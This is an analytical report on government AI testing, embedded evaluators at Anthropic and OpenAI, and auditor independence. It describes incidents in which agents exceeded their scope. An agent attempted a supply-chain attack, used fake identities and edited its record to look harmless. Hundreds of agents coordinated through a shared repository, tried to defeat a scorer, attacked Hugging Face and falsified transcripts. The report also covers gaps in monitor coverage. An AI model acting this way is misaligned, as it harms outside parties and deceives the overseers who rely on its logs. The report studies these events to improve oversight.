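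In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project, researched its maintainers, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

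| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so the figures of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for Sol are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI warned that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

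It is also hard to say how far the agents disobeyed. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering or explained what they could use the internet for. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. But according to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. In some runs, an agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside its scope. AISI could not determine when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

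AISI's security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped the runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions in real time. AISI admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

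The clearest changes after the incident were to AISI's own methods. It promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review by METR. In October, it published an update on its security and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The developers announced less. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts of the Mythos 5 runs. Neither step changes a model, though a developer would reasonably want to understand the behaviour before trying to train it away.

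The episode is good evidence that AISI will publish findings that embarrass it. It also shows that testing can be dangerous, because the access that makes a government test informative, with safeguards off and realistic conditions, also allowed the agents to reach strangers.

### A different picture of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

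AISI, however, reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's simulation used its staff's ordinary coding work, whereas AISI looked for one kind of unsanctioned attack. A model could behave better in thousands of routine tasks and still carry out that attack more often. Greater skill could also explain part of the rise, because Astra may complete attacks that Sol would have attempted but failed to complete. Testers would have to count attempts as well as successes to separate skill from willingness.

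This is one of the more useful findings a government tester has published, because anyone who read only the developer's summary would have expected the opposite. It is much less clear that it had any effect. AISI tested Astra before its release, but neither AISI nor OpenAI has disclosed whether OpenAI knew of the finding when it launched the model. OpenAI revised the system card several times in September. None of the revisions it listed mentions AISI's result, though one on 9 September added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

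### Results since the summer

Few of these results have appeared under CAISI's own name. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Such a comparison serves CAISI's interest in international competition, but the public still depends largely on what developers choose to repeat about CAISI's findings on American models before their release.

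In a study published in October, AISI examined a safeguard for open-weight protein models, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone later fine-tunes the model. Durability matters more for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

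In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. As of 25 November, AISI's blog had no results for the model, and the blog's newest posts were two from 26 October.

### Has a government finding delayed a release?

None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an AISI or CAISI test finding. Government testers did affect what the companies released. AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards for weeks before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came out, and AISI and CAISI both tested Anthropic's classifiers before launch.

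The American government changed two releases in June 2026, but neither change is known to have resulted from a government test. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later the government imposed the export controls that barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the models for everyone.

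Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

Anthropic argued that the Amazon finding was minor. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought well of the old safeguards too,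 its tests are unlikely to have been the reason for the suspension.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. A government can evidently force a change within days, but here it acted on a private company's finding about a model already on sale, and government testers became involved afterwards.

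In the second case, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6, and the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process the long-term default, as it explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It linked the request to the June executive order, whose testing framework did not exist yet, according to Fortune (2026).

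The request reportedly followed concerns in the two White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology. TechSpot (2026) reported that officials believed a staggered release would give intelligence agencies time to identify threats. Most customers therefore had to wait for general release, but OpenAI named no government test result that had prompted the delay. Officials may have had such a result, or they may only have wanted time to look for threats.

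OpenAI attributed Astra's stricter safeguards to the break-in at Hugging Face and to its own assessment that the model might reach the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI reported that, on an internal benchmark of 20 recent, serious flaws in a browser component, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. A company with such evidence may not need a government institute to prompt it to add safeguards.

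### Would the developers have found the flaws anyway?

A developer that fixes a flaw after a government report might soon have found it anyway. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, and Anthropic runs public programmes that reward people for reporting weaknesses. No published case compares the outcome with what would have happened without the institutes.

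There are some reasons to think government testers added something. CAISI combined two kinds of expertise to turn two apparently harmless flaws into a working attack. The institutes can also draw on intelligence about real attackers, and Anthropic reported that long collaboration helped outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities. But Anthropic also valued the number and variety of reports from its public programmes, so some of the testers' simpler findings may have duplicated those reports.

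Developers could estimate the institutes' contribution by comparing lists. Suppose AISI found 12 flaws, the other testers found 20, and six were on both lists. AISI alone would then have found six, which is a direct measure of what it added. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there were altogether. The other testers caught half of AISI's flaws, so if they caught half of all flaws, their 20 imply a total of about 40:

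12 × 20 / 6 = 40.

The two lists contain 26 different flaws, which would leave about 14 undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that all flaws were equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would find the easy ones first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of the total too low. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have the records for such a comparison and could publish the totals without describing the flaws.

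## Assessors who work inside the developer

AISI's weekly exchanges with OpenAI gave its testers far more than most outsiders get, but OpenAI still chose what to send them. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company and look at the evidence themselves. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues say assessors should have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. Embedded assessors usually work in the developer's offices. A remote assessor with an employee's permissions could in theory do the same job, but would find it harder to talk to staff, and the developer would have to expose more of its secrets over the internet.

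### Remote tests and reviews of finished reports

A remote tester with API access to a checkpoint can find out how the model responds to prompts, but not which tools the company's own agents can use or whether anyone monitors them. The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for the tester. But the tester would have to trust that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date, because developers constantly change their models' tools and permissions.

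Some outsiders instead review a safety report that the developer has already written. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming a developer's own evaluations and claims as one use of third-party assessment. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its review of the sabotage report is an example of this kind of assessment. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tuned the models itself to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and asked outside experts, including METR, to review its method.

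Reviewing a developer's safety report takes much less effort than repeating the developer's work, and it exposes fewer secrets. But the reviewer starts from the developer's argument and chosen evidence. If a sabotage report relies on monitors to catch a misbehaving agent, for example, a reviewer can ask how often the monitors failed in the developer's tests, while an embedded assessor can test them directly by attacking them.

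### Three weeks at Anthropic

In its March 2026 pilot, METR sent a staff member to work on site at Anthropic. The staff member found several weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents that the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

The pilot tested whether the system monitors the right activity and detects misbehaviour. METR's public account mentions no check on whether staff respond to alarms in time. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up, and the account describes no procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

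One embedded assessor found faults that Anthropic's engineers had missed, which is good evidence that embedding can work when the developer cooperates. The result gives little indication of how many faults remain. Anthropic also volunteered, and a company with worse monitoring might not have.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's second embedded assessment, conducted with Redwood Research, followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a known vulnerability and bring back a "flag" as proof. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the vulnerability in the required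 way. OpenAI used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that it describes as highly persistent.

OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there for others. More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

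Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. They could probably have submitted these flags and passed, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to defeat one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. About 700 agents took part in the attack, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

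One agent did much of the organising. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR also picked 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent, but even 15 per cent would mean that one agent influenced a great many others.

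The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Auditors tend to treat logs as the most reliable evidence a company can offer, but if an agent can alter the log, they need a second record that the agent cannot reach.

Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but that these did not run on the exercises. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic escapes monitoring. Even if correct, that figure gives little reassurance, because 0.1 per cent of a million agents would be 1,000, more than the number that attacked Hugging Face. An assessor therefore needs to know which activity goes unmonitored as well as how much.

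### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put its data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second, they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set.

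The investigators corrected at least one misunderstanding during the extra visits. "PHASEONE" appeared often on the message board, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after two days, they might have missed this.

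After six days on site, the investigators still had large gaps in their evidence. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. By one estimate, about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some runs had ended early or their software had reset. To read all 1,300 transcripts, three people would each have had to finish about 72 extremely long transcripts a day, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". For example, the program that sorted the messages was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that METR merged the two categories.

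The AI analysis used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The total is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole audit at the lowest assurance level.

OpenAI also limited what the investigation covered, including the period, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, so their work does not confirm it.

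The result is a detailed and fairly convincing account of what the agents did, but it does not cover why the company's controls failed or whether the repairs would prevent another attack, both of which an auditor would have had to examine.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues published their paper on 21 September 2026, less than a month after METR's report. They use the two pilots and the experience of other inspected industries to work out what a developer and an assessor should agree on before an assessment starts. The table lists their seven questions, the options they consider and their recommendations.

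| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and the alignment of models |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, with the same access as comparable employees and a stated reason for any refusal |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
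| When to assess | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms | Access rights, handling of secrets, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these before work begins |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, and a published response from the developer |
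| Where to take serious concerns | Nowhere, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee first, then the board; a government body as the arrangements mature |

Charnock and colleagues chose the three areas in the first row because they concern a developer's own use of AI, which outsiders can hardly assess without access to internal systems. Assessors could test the monitors directly and check the developer's published figures for how much the monitors catch. In METR's experiments, giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52 to 80 per cent. Assessors would also follow alarms through to the people who review them. Anthropic admits that it has not extensively evaluated this review stage of its own system.

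Assessors could test the limits on agents by instructing a capable model to try to escape from its closed environment and timing how long the company takes to notice. They could also compare the passwords, data and computing power an agent can reach with what it needs for its task. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of this kind. Developers may resist it because a description of the barriers would also be useful to a thief.

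Alignment is the most technically demanding of the three areas. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe problem in a reward-seeking model it called "Hacker-Opus", but the model showed a strong tendency to join in when researchers simulated the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who only checked that the developer had run its tests would have passed this model. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to evaluate the tests themselves as well, and to ask the company's researchers whether they expect their current methods to work in three, six and twelve months.

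Proponents of a continuous presence argue mainly that findings go out of date. With one-off visits, a developer may also invite assessors only when it expects a good result. American regulators already keep inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and the largest banks, and slaughterhouses may process animals for human food only when a federal inspector is present.

Unannounced visits, which are common in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, work less well at AI developers. A kitchen inspector can walk in and open the fridge, but a visitor to a developer needs vetting, a company laptop and permission to use the relevant systems, so the company would usually know about the visit beforehand. A resident team already has all three, so it can start a check without this advance notice.

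The recommendations fit together well, but the pilots met few of them. Both pilots were short and narrow, and neither followed the developer's repairs to completion. Escalation is the weakest part of the recommendations. A board can overrule a safety officer, but the assessors have no one else to appeal to if the board sides with management. Charnock and colleagues want a route to government for such cases, but accept that it may be hard to set up while participation is voluntary.

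### Starting from the developer's claims

Apollo Research published a different design, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, on 30 September. It centres on claims, which assessors would report on publicly. The next day Apollo applied the approach to scheming, with four claims that it thinks every safety case must make. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Apollo argues that assessors need deep and lasting access to verify the four claims.

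The two designs give assessors the same access but start the work from different points. If the developer claims that its monitors cover all agents with access to the weights, the assessor can look for an agent they miss, and readers will know exactly what the verdict refers to. A specific claim also makes it easier to decide when the assessment is complete. But a developer that makes few claims, or vague ones, gives the assessor little to check. Apollo's list of required claims partly solves this problem, because a missing claim would be a finding.

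A list can still omit something nobody thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have asked a developer to show that its agents could not use a software repository as a message board. An assessor who explores a whole area, as Charnock and colleagues propose, is more likely to find such a problem, but may still miss it. It is probably sensible to use both approaches, and to let assessors reserve some time for whatever looks odd once they are inside.

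OpenAI instead gives each of its four assessors a narrow assignment. This limits how much any one outsider learns, which is a reasonable way to protect secrets. But OpenAI also decides in advance which questions matter, and a problem that falls between two assignments may go unexamined.

### What the companies promised and what they set up

On 12 September Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

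Within a week, Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

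The arrangement closest to Amodei's promise began on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that METR staff had started working inside the company. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, but customer data, exchanges with lawyers and details of the models' architecture are off limits. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions.

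METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Accenture must therefore have had less access than METR in October, even though Anthropic had introduced it as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

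METR has promised to publish its risk assessments. If a team started in mid-October and followed the quarterly schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend, its first report would be due by mid-January 2027. The new terms could change METR's work considerably. Its earlier assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By then, METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations.

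So far Anthropic has come closer to its pledge than OpenAI, whose assessors get only the access their assignments require. But most of what the public knows about METR's access comes from Anthropic. METR's own account of what it asked for and did not get would be better evidence.

### What embedding costs

The developer's most obvious worry is that an embedded assessor will learn its secrets. Embedded assessors learn more than remote ones, some of it by accident, from an overheard conversation or a diagram on a whiteboard. Employees may also tell them about concerns they have never raised with their managers. The company may consider that a leak, but for the public it is one of the better reasons to have an assessor on site.

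Developers can supervise assessors on site and, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, require a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to measure whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its chain of thought, which could make the model harder to monitor. Anthropic's caution is understandable, but an assessor who doesn't know that the architecture has changed may not think to measure this. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

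Legal risk is harder to manage. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report on the breach. An embedded assessor's notes could likewise end up in a lawsuit against the developer. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer can refuse one and so avoid creating documents that its opponents can demand. The developer and assessor can agree that the assessor will warn the developer of any such demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will still have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be worthless.

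The staff time needed to host assessors seems more tolerable, because companies already vet and set up new employees in much the same way. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Preventing one incident of that size might justify years of hosting, although nobody knows how many incidents a resident team would prevent.

The shortage of people is more serious for the assessors. While six METR employees work at Anthropic, they cannot test models elsewhere. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examination of large banks, but Krell replies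 that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell works in an industry that sells security services, but the transcripts at OpenAI support him, since three capable people could not read the evidence from a single incident. American nuclear plants also have small resident teams, with at least two inspectors each, but a reactor changes far more slowly than a developer's software.

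People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to embarrass each other. METR, whose investigators spent only six days on site, acknowledged a related pressure in its report on OpenAI. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

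Nuclear and financial regulators rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too friendly with the companies they inspect, but few people are qualified to replace an AI assessor, and each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that non-embedded staff from the assessor's organisation could periodically review the findings. Anthropic's terms may make that difficult because, to protect the company's secrets, they bar even the METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. The people best placed to notice that the team has become too friendly may therefore never read its evidence.

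## Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

Friendships between assessors and a developer's staff can threaten an auditor's independence. The developer can also influence an audit by choosing a lenient auditor beforehand or refusing permission to publish afterward. An auditor may be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to check six parts of independence separately.

| Question | What to check |
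|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Who made the appointment, and whether the developer can reject members of the team |
| Who pays? | Fees, free computing and the auditor's other income |
| Who sets the scope? | The contract, and any requests the developer refused |
| Who controls publication? | Rights to approve, edit or redact the report, and the permitted grounds |
| What other business do they share? | Consulting, joint sales, shareholdings and job offers |
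| Can staff speak freely? | Rules on who may talk to the auditor, and how the company treated those who did |

### An experiment on pollution auditors

In Gujarat, India, many polluting factories must commission a yearly environmental audit, and they ordinarily choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different arrangements would make the audits more honest. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years.

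Under the new rules, each factory got an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in chimney smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

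The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the usual spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their results in favor of clients who hire and pay them, and there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would be immune. But the experimenters changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, pooled fees or repeat checks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pooling fees alone would be enough for AI audits.

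Random assignment is difficult in a market with few developers and few auditors. If four organisations are qualified to audit a developer and two of them already do other work for it, only two remain for the draw. The one chosen will probably be assigned to the same developer again within a few years. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one factory had hundreds of other potential clients, whereas an AI auditor who annoys one of five leading developers may lose a fifth of the market.

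Repeat checks also deter less when there are few audits. If checkers repeat one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). At the same rate, an auditor who writes one misleading report a year has only a 20 per cent chance of having it checked. With so few reports, checkers could cover them all, but only some of the contents can be checked by repeating the work. A second team can recount log entries or redraw a sample of records, much as an engineer can repeat a chimney reading, but it can't settle whether a model has a hidden aim in the same way.

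The factories also had to accept the auditor randomly assigned to them, and a regulator could order them to close. A developer in a voluntary arrangement can refuse an auditor or ignore its advice.

### What went wrong at Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) attribute Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud to its fear of upsetting a valuable client. Enron could also influence who examined its books. After Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

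The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has separate rules for several parts of auditor independence. It bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It has a committee of independent directors choose and oversee the auditor, so that executives no longer hire their own auditors. The lead partner must leave the account after five years, and senior members of an audit team must wait a year before taking certain top posts at the client. The act also protects employees who report fraud, and it created a public board to inspect audit firms, funded mainly by fees on listed companies.

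Listed companies still pay their own auditors under the rules Congress passed, so legislators evidently thought that tightening other rules would make this conflict of interest tolerable. It is harder to judge whether they were right than in Gujarat, because the new rules applied to all listed companies and left no comparable group under the old ones.

Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, leaving four large accounting firms instead of five. AI auditing has even fewer experienced organisations, so a regulator might hesitate to punish one severely.

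### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
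2. **Several viewpoints.** A developer should embed more than one organisation and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, with redactions only for limited reasons and a limited time.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Unflattering findings should not expose evaluators to vindictive lawsuits or cost them their funding.
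5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, and talk to relevant staff one to one.

These conditions cover most of the six parts, but they let the developer choose the evaluator. A developer could still pick the most sympathetic of several properly independent organisations.

Many of the signatories run or work for evaluators and would benefit if developers accepted the list. The ban on other significant business also favours small specialist groups over the large consulting firms that might compete with them. The ban is still sensible, and it is similar to the rule Congress adopted after Enron.

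### Accenture, METR and the question of money

Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment on the day the Forum published its conditions. Anthropic chose Accenture, and it will fund the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reported. The Forum's conditions would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture if the payment did not depend on the findings, but the joint business group almost certainly breaks them.

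Accenture might still do good work, because its specialists can find a flaw in a safeguard whoever pays them, and Anthropic can check the flaw for itself. The conflict of interest matters more when Accenture judges how serious a problem is, or decides whether to publish something that would put off the large firms it promotes Anthropic's tools to. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by keeping Accenture on technical work and leaving public verdicts to an organisation with no such partnership.

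Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's annual budget. That is enough to train many evaluators, but they would be trained in an organisation that depends on selling to developers and their customers. Anthropic told reporters that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources" instead of from direct payments.

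METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It also took no fee from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it used the company's computing credits, which OpenAI counts as a form of compensation for assessors. The credits are less worrying than cash because METR could spend them only on the investigation, but OpenAI could have limited the work by withholding them.

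Although METR declines fees, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. Such ties are common in a small field and do not show that a finding is wrong. METR would answer its critics best by listing its donors and its staff's former employers and shareholdings alongside each report, so that readers can judge the ties.

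Two of OpenAI's four assessors also raise questions about shared business interests. Apollo Research (2026) gave up its non-profit structure in January to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and set up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with a monitor for AI agents. A developer that Apollo assesses could therefore also become its customer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information cited by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under the November agreement, Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. That may be valuable, but it is closer to contract research than to an audit.

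OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This meets the Forum's rule on rewards, but an assessor who hopes for another contract next year may feel much the same pressure as one whose pay does depend on the results. Koivula and Tlaie list other ways an assessor can lose independence without being bribed, such as relying on one company for most of their income, holding shares in it from an earlier job, or hoping to work there later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address some of these conflicts.

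### Scope and publication

In November 2026 OpenAI chose its assessors and agreed a different scope with each. In many cases it also approves the individual members of the team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Checking team members for criminal records or links to foreign intelligence is reasonable, but Enron's complaint about Bass shows the risk of also giving a client a say over which expert examines it. A developer could reject team members only on listed security grounds and let the assessor disclose each rejection.

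METR's first assignment covers a single large training run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, though an auditor would normally make that question a high priority.

Publication rights have improved in some cases, but contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were also confidential, so assessors were not free to reveal which restrictions they had accepted. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It let METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular publish reports on its models, but outsiders could not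 tell whether it had blocked other reports.

Apollo's 2026 terms are considerably better. It will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limits, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions in public "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. Readers may then learn that information is missing and how much its absence weakens the conclusion.

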